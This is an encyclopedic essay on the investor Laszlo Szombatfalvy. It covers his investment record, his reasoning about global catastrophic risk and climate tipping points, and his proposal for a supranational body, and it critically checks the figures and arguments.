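# Laszlo Szombatfalvy: refugee, investor and founder of the Global Challenges Foundation

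## From Budapest to the Stockholm stock exchange

Laszlo Szombatfalvy (9 October 1927 – 10 August 2022) was a Hungarian-born investor and author who lived in Stockholm. He came to Sweden as a refugee in 1956, made a fortune on the stock exchange, and gave about half of it to start the Global Challenges Foundation, which he chaired until his death. The foundation works on global catastrophic risks. According to *A Swedish Billionaire Invites Ideas for a New UN* (Nastranis, 2017), it uses the term for risks that threaten the survival of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Ten per cent is now about 800 million people.

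Most readers outside Sweden first heard of Szombatfalvy in 2016 or 2017, when his foundation offered $5 million for better ways of making global decisions. Swedish investors had known of him for much longer. Nastranis calls the foundation's approach objective and scientific, and traces it to the risk analysis Szombatfalvy used in five decades of investing. His investment record is therefore part of the case for listening to him on larger subjects, and is worth checking.

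### From law student to full-time investor

Szombatfalvy was born in Budapest and began to study law after the Second World War. He soon changed to art studies, then the subject least exposed to politics, according to *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, a short biography on the Global Challenges Foundation's website. Accounts differ on when he became a magician. According to the foundation's biography, he worked as a professional illusionist before he left Hungary. In the other account, he arrived in Sweden empty-handed and took a variety of jobs, including performing magic in the refugee camps. Both are probably true, since a man who already knew the trade would have been the obvious person to perform in a camp.

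He was 29 when he fled, according to the online magazine Big Think. He turned 29 on 9 October 1956, so he would have left at the earliest two weeks before the Hungarian uprising against Soviet domination began, and possibly some weeks after Soviet troops had crushed it.

In Sweden he went to business school and then took a job in the finance department of Swedish Shell. The most detailed account of these years in English is Nordangård's blog post *Scientific racism, malthusian elitism, and dangerous techno-utopian ideas*, which treats the foundation as part of an elite plan for world government. Its interpretations need a good deal of caution, but for the career Nordangård cites the obituary in the business daily Dagens Industri, and his details fit the other sources. He writes that Szombatfalvy left Shell in 1971 after twelve years, which would mean he joined in about 1959. In his spare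 time Szombatfalvy learned how the stock market worked, and in the mid-1960s he started trading with SEK 6,000.

According to the foundation's biography, Szombatfalvy then became a full-time "broker", which is probably a loose translation. A broker buys and sells for clients, but the same page ranks him among the world's most successful private investors, who trade with their own money.

In 1973, according to Nordangård, Szombatfalvy contacted Björn Franzon, the stock market commentator of the business magazine Affärsvärlden, and began contributing to the magazine without joining its staff. He also owned part of Alfred Berg Asset Management, through which he befriended the investor Patrik Brummer, among others. He specialised in property companies, and during the 1980s he became one of the most successful investors in Sweden. He stopped actively managing his shares around his sixtieth birthday,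 in October 1987, when his wealth was estimated at SEK 250 million. He then turned his attention to threats facing humanity, the subject of the book he published in 2009.

### How he valued a share

Szombatfalvy was a long-term investor who looked for low-risk companies whose shares sold for less than they were worth. He had no formula for finding them. He thoroughly studied each company, its industry and its managers, and he also studied the market, partly by interviewing people who worked in it. From this research he made an optimistic and a pessimistic long-term forecast of how fast the company's dividend would grow.

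He cared most about return on equity, the company's profit in relation to its own capital, because it shows how much the company could pay out and how fast it could grow. Suppose a company has SEK 100 of its own capital behind each share and earns 15 per cent on it, or SEK 15 a year. It pays a dividend of SEK 6 and keeps SEK 9. The next year it has SEK 109 to work with, and if it still earns 15 per cent and pays out the same share of its profit, profit and dividend both rise by 9 per cent. If it had paid out all SEK 15, it would have had nothing new to invest and the dividend would have stayed the same. Return on equity thus limits dividends and growth taken together, at least for a company that neither borrows more nor issues new shares.

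The share's value depends on how fast the dividend is expected to grow. A textbook rule, not Szombatfalvy's own, divides next year's dividend by the difference between the return an investor demands and the dividend's growth rate. If an investor demands 12 per cent a year from the company above and the dividend grows by 9 per cent, the share is worth 6 / (0.12 − 0.09) = SEK 200. If the return on equity drops to 8 per cent, the company still pays SEK 6 but keeps only SEK 2, so growth falls to 2 per cent and the share is worth 6 / (0.12 − 0.02) = SEK 60.

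Someone who buys at SEK 150 has already paid for much of the good case and stands to lose SEK 90 if the bad one comes true. At SEK 65, the loss would be only SEK 5. The company is the same, but the lower price reduces the risk, which is why Szombatfalvy associated cheap shares with low risk. The gap between the two forecasts also matters, because a wide gap suggests that the buyer does not know the company's future well enough to pay much for the shares.

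The method's weak point is its forecasts, which rest on Szombatfalvy's own judgement of managers and industries. A pessimistic forecast protects the buyer only if it is pessimistic enough. Because the method has no formula, researchers cannot test it on old share prices, and the main evidence that it worked is the money he made.

His best-known holding at least fits the description. He reportedly kept most of his private fortune in 10 million shares of Castellum, a listed company that owns offices, shops and warehouses in southern Sweden and Denmark. In Castellum's *Annual Report 2013* (2014), the chief executive, Henrik Saxborn, lists steady growth with low risk-taking among the ideas behind the company. Castellum's policy was that its loans should not permanently exceed 55 per cent of the value of its property. Its dividend rose every year from 2004 to 2013, from SEK 2.38 to SEK 4.25 a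 share, or about 6.7 per cent a year. The company raised the dividend even for 2008, when it lost SEK 4.04 a share.

### The reported 30 per cent a year

English-language reports agree that Szombatfalvy earned an average of 30 per cent a year, but differ slightly on over how many years. Turula (2016), in *This Swedish Billionaire Has Issued a $5 Million Award* for Business Insider Nordic, gives 45 years. Daily News Hungary's *Swedish businessman of Hungarian origin offers money* repeats Business Insider's figure, so it is not independent confirmation. Big Think gives 46 years.

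At 30 per cent a year, SEK 6,000 grows to about SEK 1.05 billion over 46 years (6,000 × 1.3⁴⁶). Reports in 2013 put his fortune at SEK 1 billion. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who knew the first and last sums could have worked out the rate from them. It also depends on the number of years, since the total after 45 years is only about SEK 805 million.

The estimate of SEK 250 million in 1987 does not fit steady growth at all. At 30 per cent a year from 1965, he would have had about SEK 1.9 million by then, less than a hundredth of the estimate. And if SEK 250 million had gone on growing at 30 per cent, he would have had some SEK 230 billion by 2013. Taking 1965 as the starting year, the reported sums imply these rates:

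| Period | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1987 | SEK 6,000 | SEK 250 million | about 62 per cent |
| 1987–2013 | SEK 250 million | SEK 1 billion | about 5.5 per cent |
| 1965–2013 | SEK 6,000 | SEK 1 billion | about 28.5 per cent |

If the sums are roughly right, the 30 per cent average combines very high returns while he traded full time, or nearly so, with much lower ones after he stopped.

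The figure of 62 per cent a year is doubtful. Berkshire Hathaway, the American investor Warren Buffett's company, has gained about 20 per cent a year since 1965, which is among the most admired investment records. A higher rate is more plausible for Szombatfalvy because a person with a few thousand kronor can buy shares that trade too thinly for a large fund, and because the Stockholm exchange rose steeply in the 1980s. But the SEK 250 million probably did not all grow from the original SEK 6,000. He drew a salary until 1971 and could have added savings from it. If he had started with SEK 60,000, the rate needed to reach SEK 250 million would fall to about 46 per cent. Any shares he bought with borrowed money would also have increased both the growth of his own capital and his risk.

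The dates are also imprecise. He started in "the mid-1960s", and moving the start by a year in either direction changes the rate to about 59 or 66 per cent. The end date may matter more, because his sixtieth birthday fell ten days before the worldwide stock market crash of 19 October 1987, and an estimate from early October could have been very different from one made in November.

After 1987, by contrast, the figure of 5.5 per cent a year probably understates how well his shares did, because it counts only what he still had in 2013, after taxes, living costs and gifts. Castellum's shares returned 13 per cent a year over the ten years to 2013, about the same as the stock market, according to its annual report. The dividend for 2013 alone comes to SEK 42.5 million on 10 million shares, and the final figure leaves out whatever he spent or gave away from such dividends. Some of the slow growth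 may still have been real, because the Swedish property market collapsed in the early 1990s and he had specialised in property companies.

Szombatfalvy turned a small sum, plus an unknown amount of savings, into something like SEK 250 million in a little over two decades. "Thirty per cent a year for 46 years" is therefore a poor description of his record, even if the arithmetic roughly works. His result would be extraordinary even with a generous allowance for the savings, but it rests on estimates of a private fortune, not on audited accounts like those a fund manager has to publish.

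### The billionaire and the magician

Szombatfalvy's billion was in kronor. The Swedish word *miljardär* means someone who has a thousand million, in Sweden normally kronor. English-language writers translated this as "Swedish billionaire", which most of their readers will have taken to mean dollars. At the average 2013 exchange rate of about 6.5 kronor to the dollar, SEK 1 billion was worth some $154 million, less than a sixth of a billion dollars. The dollar value also depends on the year of conversion. Turula values Szombatfalvy's gift of more than half a billion kronor at $50 million, which reflects the weaker krona of 2016. At the 2013 rate, SEK 500 million was about $77 million.

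The value of the Castellum shares is roughly consistent with the reported billion. Castellum reported a long-term net asset value of SEK 107 a share at the end of 2013, so 10 million shares represented about SEK 1.07 billion of property and other assets after debts. This is only a rough check, because a share's market price can be well above or below its net asset value, and the reported fortune presumably includes the half that he gave away.

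Swedish financial journalists usually mentioned Szombatfalvy's past as a magician when they wrote about his investing. In 2011, Aktiespararna, the Swedish shareholders' association, published a profile that called him a magician and an "anonymous stock legend". The business magazine Veckans Affärer ran a headline in 2015 saying that he had fled from war, become a billionaire and was now going to save the world. Andreas Cervenka wrote about him repeatedly in the daily Svenska Dagbladet, with one headline about a magician who became a billionaire and another warning that a stock market crash could come at any time. Dagens Industri also called him a stock legend when he died in 2022. The phrase "anonymous stock legend" suggests that he was famous among people who followed shares long before the general public had any reason to know of him.

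Abroad, Szombatfalvy became known as the Warren Buffett of Sweden. Turula made the comparison in 2016, adding that both men had started life in very humble circumstances, and Nastranis repeated it in February 2017. The comparison is reasonable for their methods, since both men looked for good companies at low prices and held them for a long time, but it fits their origins poorly. Buffett's father was a stockbroker and a member of the United States Congress, while Szombatfalvy started again at 29 in a country where he had nothing.

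The highest praise came from Magnus Angenfelt, who had analysed shares for a living and helped to start Manticore, a hedge fund. In his 2014 book on the world's 99 greatest investors, he ranked Szombatfalvy first in Sweden and third in the world. His judgement carries some weight because he worked in the same market. But any such ranking relies heavily on reported returns, so it is not independent evidence that the returns were as high as reported.

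## How he measured risk

Szombatfalvy began worrying about threats to humanity well before he left the stock market. In the early 1980s he telephoned Anders Wijkman, then head of the Swedish Red Cross, and offered to help pay for a feature film against nuclear weapons. He hoped Wijkman could persuade a director such as Ingmar Bergman to make it. Wijkman tried but failed. Wijkman tells the story in his foreword to *Vår tids största utmaningar* (2009), the book in which Szombatfalvy set out his views. Robert Skole's English translation, *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, is dated 2010, and the foundation's website offers the book in six languages. Szombatfalvy later wrote another book, about moral decisions.

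In *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, Szombatfalvy admits that he is no scientist. He organises general knowledge around risk and applies this approach to four linked "mega-problems" that no country can solve alone: environmental damage, climate change, political violence and poverty. He defines environmental damage as human activity, such as overfishing, that harms people more than it helps them in the long run. Climate change also fits this definition, but he treats it separately because it had become a political issue of the highest level. Political violence includes war, genocide and terrorism, and its greatest danger is the use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Poverty is the least likely of the four to destroy humanity, but it causes the most suffering today.

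He complained mainly that nobody had published estimates of how likely the worst outcomes were, although people routinely make such estimates when much less is at stake. He had done something similar himself when he made a good and a bad forecast for a share. The complaint was largely fair, at least about economics. As late as 2021, Dietz, Rising and colleagues wrote in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* that climate economists had only recently begun to model tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes drastically.

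### From a house fire to a sick child

Szombatfalvy defined risk as having two components, the possible damage and the probability that it will happen. People mix these up in everyday speech. If they say someone takes "a great risk" by jumping five metres onto a stone floor, they can mean that he may hurt himself badly, that he will probably hurt himself, or both. Risk assessment weighs both components against the sacrifice needed to reduce either.

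For ordinary economic damage, he multiplies the cost of the damage by its probability. Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is 400,000 × 0.0005 = $200 a year, which is also the insurance premium before the insurer adds its costs and profit. This works because money can replace the house and because the insurer covers many houses. If it insures 10,000 of them, it can expect five fires a year at a total cost of $2 million, which 10,000 premiums of $200 cover exactly.

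Szombatfalvy argues that multiplying the probability of a loss by its size fails when money cannot repair the damage, as with a death or permanently worse living conditions. The size of the possible loss then matters much more than its probability. He adds that a mathematician would call infinity multiplied by a small fraction "very infinite".

Szombatfalvy gives the example of a couple in a rather poor country whose little daughter has a rare illness. It kills 30 per cent of untreated children, while those who get an expensive treatment abroad recover completely. The parents have no savings, so they borrow the money and live much more frugally for five years. Szombatfalvy asks what they would have done if the risk had been 5 per cent or 1 per cent. He thinks hardly anyone would expect them to cut their sacrifice in proportion. If the girl died, they would have to live with having put their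 material comfort first.

He is probably right about the parents, but the example does not show that multiplication fails, because a very large but finite loss explains their choice just as well as an infinite one. Suppose they regard their daughter's death as 1,000 times worse than the cost of the treatment. Removing a 30 per cent risk is then worth 300 times the cost, removing a 5 per cent risk 50 times, and removing a 1 per cent risk ten times. They would borrow the money in all three cases, and would refuse only if the risk fell below 1 in 1,000.

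### How small is negligible?

Szombatfalvy calls a probability negligible when people in general act as if it were zero, even though the damage could be very large. His reason is that people who wanted to avoid every chance of death could never leave home. He estimated the limit from the risk that air travellers accept. Commercial aviation had about one crash per million flights. He argues that neither the authorities nor the passengers would tolerate one crash per thousand flights, and guesses that they would accept at most one per 100,000, ten times the actual rate.

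He makes a similar calculation for Swedish car journeys, then sets a limit for accidents that kill between one and several hundred people. Based on the aviation figures, the limit is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. He calls this conclusion unscientific but quite reasonable.

The limit also determines how much to give up. His general rule is that the sacrifice a measure requires must not exceed its benefit. For a large and irrevocable loss with a non-negligible probability, he considers any sacrifice reasonable if it is smaller than the potential damage. Because this compares the sacrifice with the whole loss, however improbable, the justified sacrifice jumps from nothing to almost the whole loss once the probability crosses the limit. Taken literally, the rule would justify giving up 90 per cent of what the world has to remove a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing everything.

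Szombatfalvy did not go that far in practice. On climate, he asked for emissions to be cut as fast and deeply as was reasonable given the cost. He accepted that people would disagree about the right amount, partly because they value the sacrifices differently and partly for moral reasons.

### Five tipping points

To estimate the probability of climate catastrophes, he turned to a survey by Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. They questioned 52 experts in 2005 and 2006 about large changes in the climate system, and 43 of them gave probabilities. Each expert stated a lower and an upper probability for three ranges of warming up to 2200. Szombatfalvy condensed the answers on five changes into single percentages:

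| Event | Below 2.7 °C | 2.7–4.7 °C | 4.7–8.7 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation weakens by at least 80 per cent | 6 | 17 | 34 |
| Greenland loses all or almost all its ice | 20 | 43 | 67 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | 18 | 29 | 49 |
| At least half of the Amazon rainforest dies | 17 | 31 | 45 |
| El Niño becomes more persistent | 8 | 19 | 31 |

The Atlantic overturning circulation, which he calls the Gulf Stream, is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north. El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall over several continents. The temperature ranges look odd because he added the 0.7 °C of warming before 2000 to the survey's limits of 2, 4 and 8 °C, which were measured from that year.

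The experts were less certain than his percentages suggest. According to Kriegler and colleagues, a third of the probability intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. They relied mainly on the lower bounds, both to be conservative and because simply asking about an event can lead experts to give it some probability. From these bounds, they calculated at least a 16 per cent chance that one or more of the five systems would tip in the middle range of warming, and at least a 56 per cent chance in the highest. The summary by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where Kriegler worked, is closer to Szombatfalvy's figure for Greenland. According to that summary, almost all the experts put the probability of melting above 50 per cent with more than 4 °C of warming.

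He also made two mistakes with opposite effects. His table gives the probability that the events occur before 2200, but the survey asked whether warming would trigger them by then, meaning start them or make them inevitable. Greenland's ice would take centuries to melt after that. His second mistake lowered his figures, because he counted experts who gave no probability as if they had answered zero. Two of the 15 experts on Greenland gave none. One thought the event too far in the future to estimate, and the other thought a melt lasting at least 600 years was too slow to be dangerous, but neither had called it unlikely. Without them, his figures for Greenland would rise to about 23, 50 and 77 per cent.

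He overstates the table's findings in one place, where he writes that the experts thought it most probable that several of the changes would occur even with warming below 2.7 °C. The five probabilities in that column add up to 0.69, which is the expected number of changes. That number would have to be above 1 for two or more changes to be more likely than not. The table does support his more modest conclusion that the probabilities are far from negligible.

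### Runaway warming

Szombatfalvy most feared a warming process that would continue without further human emissions. Warming thaws frozen ground and sediments, which release methane and carbon dioxide, and these gases cause more warming. He found few researchers willing to say publicly how much warming would start this process. One exception was Sergej Zimov, who had run a research station in Siberia for many years. Zimov told the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that all permafrost would melt with more than five degrees of warming, and that the critical point might come at two degrees.

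Szombatfalvy assumed that Zimov was far too pessimistic, so he used a bell curve of possible critical temperatures over a higher range. He then compared this curve with three forecasts of how much warming the existing greenhouse gases would eventually cause.

Other numbers can illustrate the method. Suppose that the critical temperature is most likely 5 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that greenhouse gases stay at 450 parts per million. One of his sources, the Met Office Hadley Centre in Britain, expected this level to cause 1.7 to 3.7 °C of warming, while a synthesis of eleven studies gave 0.8 to 6.4 °C. If the critical temperature and the warming both follow bell curves, and each range covers 90 per cent of the possibilities, the chance of passing the critical point is about 2.5 per cent with the Hadley range and 24 per cent with the synthesis range. Part of the difference arises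 because the wider range makes very high temperatures more likely. Szombatfalvy's own results also varied, but he considered none of them negligible.

The calculation depends on the assumption that such a critical temperature exists, and later research went against it. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, expected thawing permafrost to add significantly to warming but not to cause runaway warming. Jan Nitzbon and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that permafrost has no single global tipping point and thaws roughly in step with the temperature. Every further tenth of a degree still releases more carbon, but a gradual thaw rules out the scenario he called humanity's nightmare number one.

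On other tipping points, the science has moved closer to his view. Researchers once thought passing them would take more than 5 °C of warming, but *Tipping points ahead?* (2022) cites IPCC reports that put some thresholds as low as 1–2 °C. Warm-water coral reefs, which are not in his table, are already dying on a large scale, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), a summary of work by more than 160 scientists. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing* puts current warming at about 1.3–1.4 °C, above the estimated threshold for the reefs. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) reports the same assessment's warning that the world is dangerously close to tipping points for the ice sheets, the Amazon and major ocean currents.

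Newer estimates remain uncertain. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* (2018) gives a 24.8 per cent chance of passing Greenland's threshold this century even under a 1.5 °C goal, but says the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Szombatfalvy had to average opinions, but researchers can now also use models. For *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024), researchers modelled four of his five systems, all but El Niño, with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions for each temperature path. They calculated the risk as the share of runs in which at least one system tipped.

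Szombatfalvy gives no probabilities for the other three mega-problems. He sees little sense in estimating the probability of a third world war, and relies on near misses instead. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, did not pass on the alarm because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five. The incident shows that the probability of nuclear war was not negligible, but not whether the risk was greater or smaller than that of a climate catastrophe. Szombatfalvy therefore relies on judgement when he ranks political violence behind climate change and environmental damage.

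### The trouble with infinity

If a loss is infinite, multiplying it by a probability of 10 per cent or 0.001 per cent gives the same infinite expected loss. A measure that cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent then appears to achieve nothing. The philosopher Alan Hájek raised this problem in 2003 against Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He pointed out that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected value as believing.

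Szombatfalvy saw the danger and rejected the conclusion as "completely wrong". He thought the sick girl's parents would also borrow the money for a treatment that reduced her risk without removing it. They surely would, but someone who calls the loss infinite cannot explain why. The idea of an infinite loss nevertheless remained in use after the book. *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Armstrong and Pamlin, 2015), a report for his foundation, credits his work as its basis.

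His best reply is to treat "infinite" as a figure of speech for a finite loss too large to price. Measures can then be ranked by how much they reduce the probability of that loss for a given cost. He would have to give up the claim that multiplying probability by loss fails, but little else, because a 20 per cent chance of a vast loss still justifies a large sacrifice when the two are multiplied.

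He also had a rule from investing, never to gamble more than one can afford to lose, which doesn't depend on infinite values either. Suppose a bet doubles a fortune nine times out of ten and otherwise wipes it out. Each round increases the money by 80 per cent on average, but a gambler who stakes everything 20 times has only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of having anything left. Repeated small chances of ruin add up, and a gambler who has lost everything has nothing left to bet with. The rule gives less guidance when every option carries some chance of ruin. For example, very deep economic sacrifices might themselves make war more likely.

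Thresholds like his have a long history in philosophy. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating probabilities below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it. Such a limit protects against Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward so large that the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet.

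Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), show that this protection has a drawback. They imagine a series of gambles in which each step makes the prize vastly larger and the chance of winning slightly smaller. A person who accepts every step eventually stakes everything on a minute chance. To avoid this, he must at some point refuse an enormous gain because of a trivial drop in probability, or else give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Szombatfalvy's cliff is the same problem with losses in place of gains. It does little to weaken his case on climate, because the probabilities he used there are far from the cliff.

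A more practical difficulty is that one crash per million flights is a risk per flight, while the survey's probabilities cover two centuries. Someone who flies ten times a year for 50 years accepts a total risk of about 1 in 2,000, far above the supposed limit. A 20 per cent chance over 200 years is about 1 in 900 a year. This is still some 110 times the yearly risk that the same traveller accepts, 1 in 100,000, so converting the units does not show that the danger is negligible.

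Szombatfalvy reasoned that climate sceptics can hardly be more than 99 per cent sure that most experts are wrong, and that even a 1 per cent chance that the experts are right leaves a far greater risk than people accept in cars or aircraft. The logic is sound, because the probability of a catastrophe is at least the chance that the experts are right multiplied by the probability they give. For Greenland in the lowest range of warming, the experts' probability is 0.20, so the result is 0.01 × 0.20, or 1 in 500. Spread over 200 years, however, that is 1 in 100,000 a year, the same risk that a frequent flyer accepts.

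Szombatfalvy could answer that passengers choose to fly and benefit from it, whereas people living in 2200 have no say in today's emissions. He could also point out that he set his limit for accidents that kill at most several hundred people. A danger to billions of people presumably calls for a much stricter limit, but he never says how strict.

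## Why he wanted a decision-making body above states

Szombatfalvy wanted to change the world's political system some thirty years before he started a foundation for that purpose. The film he hoped Ingmar Bergman would direct was meant to oppose nuclear weapons, and he told Anders Wijkman of the Red Cross that it should also "promote a new world order". He wanted it to play in cinemas worldwide and said cost was no problem. In his 2009 book he extended the argument from nuclear weapons to all four mega-problems.

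### Three underlying causes

Szombatfalvy blamed the mega-problems on population growth, states with too much sovereignty, and poor understanding among politicians and the public. He called these causes invisible because people seldom discussed them.

Population growth raises the demand for food, energy and land, and he argued that shortages grow faster than the population. If a region needs water for 100 people but has enough for only 90, population growth of 10 per cent doubles the shortfall, from ten people's water to twenty. He also considered population growth the most important cause of poverty, because heirs divide a family farm until the plots can no longer support a household.

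Sovereignty allows governments to treat deforestation and carbon emissions as internal affairs, although everyone bears the consequences. States can still make voluntary agreements, but Szombatfalvy saw three weaknesses in them. Negotiations drag on while the problem grows, national interests shape the result, and nobody can punish a state that breaks its promise. He still held this view in 2016, when, according to Turula, he complained that politicians could not agree on climate measures, let alone on how to divide the costs. That December he told Svenska Dagbladet that pursuing a nationalist agenda at the global level was like believing that a local party boss could run a whole country.

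He thought voters would accept limits on sovereignty only once they understood the risks. Six decades without nuclear war had made them complacent, and he suspected that politicians played down dangers they could not prevent without unpopular measures. If leaders failed to create a world body for climate, he saw two things apart from good luck that might force them to act: an unmistakable climate catastrophe, or pressure from a better-informed public, perhaps especially from young people.

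Young people did mobilise after Greta Thunberg began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, and millions joined the protests in September 2019. Global emissions fell during the pandemic in 2020 but then rose to new records. In a 2024 survey for the United Nations Development Programme, covering 77 countries, 80 per cent of people wanted their governments to do more about climate change. Ignorance therefore seems a weaker explanation for inaction than he believed, although people who want stronger action may be less willing to pay for it.

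### The argument in four steps

Szombatfalvy wanted a supranational body, one whose decisions bind states, because he thought that only global action can solve global problems and that such action requires global decisions. He argued that only a supranational body could make those decisions, and that no effective one existed.

The premise about global action is too strong, because some global problems need only one capable state. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. A similar mission could one day protect the whole world from an asteroid impact. A few governments could also do a great deal about climate change. According to a table in Szombatfalvy's book, China, the United States and the European Union together emitted 15.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2007, roughly half of the world's total. Nuclear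 disarmament fits the premise better, since a single holdout can stop the others from disarming.

Action on a global scale does not always require a global decision. Germany subsidised solar power in the 2000s, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Szombatfalvy listed cheap solar power among the lucky developments that might rescue humanity, and thought it unwise to rely on them. Emissions have kept growing, so his caution was justified. But cheap solar power was only partly luck, because national governments had paid for much of its development.

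He was right that the world as a whole has no effective supranational body. Democracy Without Borders' *Reimagining Global Cooperation* describes hundreds of intergovernmental bodies with few, if any, powers to make binding decisions or enforce them. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, since its decisions bind all UN members, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The European Union shows that states can accept a supranational body, since its laws bind all 27 members and are often passed by majority vote, but those members are neighbours that chose to join.

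The last of the four claims, that only a decision-making body above states can make global decisions, is the most doubtful, because governments have made some very good ones by treaty.

### How governments saved the ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's dangerous ultraviolet radiation. Industrial chlorine compounds thinned it and opened a hole over Antarctica. Most countries banned the chemicals, and Szombatfalvy attributes this successful response to luck and low cost, since researchers found the cause quickly and the remedy was fairly cheap. He considers the use of chlorine lucky too, and quotes the chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his ozone research, as saying that the ozone layer would have disappeared over the entire globe if industry had used bromine instead.

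Scholars of treaties agree about the low cost but give more credit to the design of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty behind the bans. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), emphasises the rules that barred members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Staying out therefore became more expensive as others joined. From 1990 the rich members also helped poorer ones pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

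The incentives were unusually good from the start. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it almost $1.4 trillion in benefits, about 65 times the cost, even if no other country took part.

Climate change is harder. Suppose ten countries can each make an emissions cut that costs the country 5 and benefits all ten by 1 each. If all ten make the cut, each gains 10 and pays 5. But a country that drops out saves 5 and loses only 1, so each is tempted to drop out. If the cut cost only 0.5, every country would make it without a treaty. And if countries that dropped out lost more than 4 in trade, even the cut costing 5 would be worth making without a world authority to order it.

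The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no such penalty. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Szombatfalvy's complaint about promises without sanctions fits this case, but trade penalties are an alternative to a supranational body. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, which gives foreign exporters a reason to cut emissions. Trade penalties also have limits, because large economies can retaliate.

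The ozone treaty also contains a limited version of what he wanted. If members cannot agree on a faster phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the decision binds the minority too. States accepted this rule for a narrow technical question, and Szombatfalvy wanted them to extend it to the largest political ones.

### The global legal order

He called his proposed system a global legal order. A neutral assembly would decide global questions, and international courts would settle disputes between states and in some cases between ethnic groups. A neutral law enforcement body would replace all national armies. He rejected a world federation modelled on the United States because countries differ too much in language, culture, economy and politics. States would remain, but they would lose the freedom to do serious and unjustified harm to other countries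 or to humanity. He saw a thoroughly reformed United Nations as the natural route. Since this would take many years, he thought governments should keep negotiating in the meantime.

He wanted to replace national armies because of his thinking about nuclear weapons. He reasoned that if every state scrapped them, the United States would dominate the world with its conventional forces, so any nuclear power that distrusted it would keep its nuclear weapons. He concluded that nuclear disarmament requires general disarmament, which in turn requires a peaceful way to settle disputes. He expected savings of more than $1 trillion a year. His argument about distrust is plausible, but it also applies to his own plan. States are unlikely to give up their armies before they trust the force meant to replace them, and that force cannot protect anyone while states are better armed than it is.

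Members would not have to be democracies in the Western sense. Szombatfalvy thought such a condition would make meaningful negotiations impossible from the start, and gave China as his example. He asked instead that leaders work for their people's long-term welfare, but he did not say who would judge whether they did. Nordangård quotes the remark about democracy in his attack on the foundation but leaves out Szombatfalvy's reason, which makes the remark sound more sinister than it was.

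Szombatfalvy's later public statements were milder. In a letter that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes on its blog, he wrote that all countries needed to address the greatest threats jointly. NDTV's report on his prize for new models of global decision-making quoted him as saying, "We're trying to solve today's problems with yesterday's tools." A reader could agree with both statements and still oppose any body that overrules states.

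### Could it become a tyranny?

A force strong enough to disarm any state might be too strong for anyone to stop. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a world under one ruler would end in "soulless despotism". People under a national dictatorship can compare it with other countries and sometimes escape to one, as Szombatfalvy did in 1956, but under a world dictatorship they would have nowhere to go.

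The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument in a 2008 essay on totalitarianism. He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His figure was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. These figures are guesses. Szombatfalvy's plan would keep the states, but without armies they could do little against an authority that controlled the world's only army.

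Szombatfalvy saw the danger of abuse and wanted a "watertight" system in which no state or group of states could force through decisions that served itself at the expense of others. He admitted that there was presumably no detailed proposal for one yet, and called this the most difficult real obstacle. Without such a proposal, he could not know what the disadvantages of a global legal order would be, yet he described them as almost non-existent in theory and named only undemocratic leaders and politicians seeking special power as losers.

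If no design for a decision-making body above states can rule out abuse, Szombatfalvy wrote, people should take the one that comes closest and compare its risks with those of keeping states fully sovereign. In his view, they should adopt it only if its risks are obviously smaller.

Suppose the present system carries a 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe this century and a world authority would cut this to 4 per cent. If a lasting tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the authority is the better choice as long as the chance of tyranny is below 12 per cent. If the two are equally bad, that chance must be below 6 per cent. Nobody knows these numbers with any confidence, so the word "obviously" favours the present system. The test is still better than his limit for negligible risks, which doesn't help when both options are dangerous.

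Governments could also apply the test to each part of the plan separately. It would be hard for an assembly that sets emission limits to become a tyranny while member states kept their armies and could leave. Most of the danger comes from the force that would enforce the law. In his best case for the near future, Szombatfalvy hoped for a supranational body that dealt only with climate, which passes his test far more easily than the full legal order.

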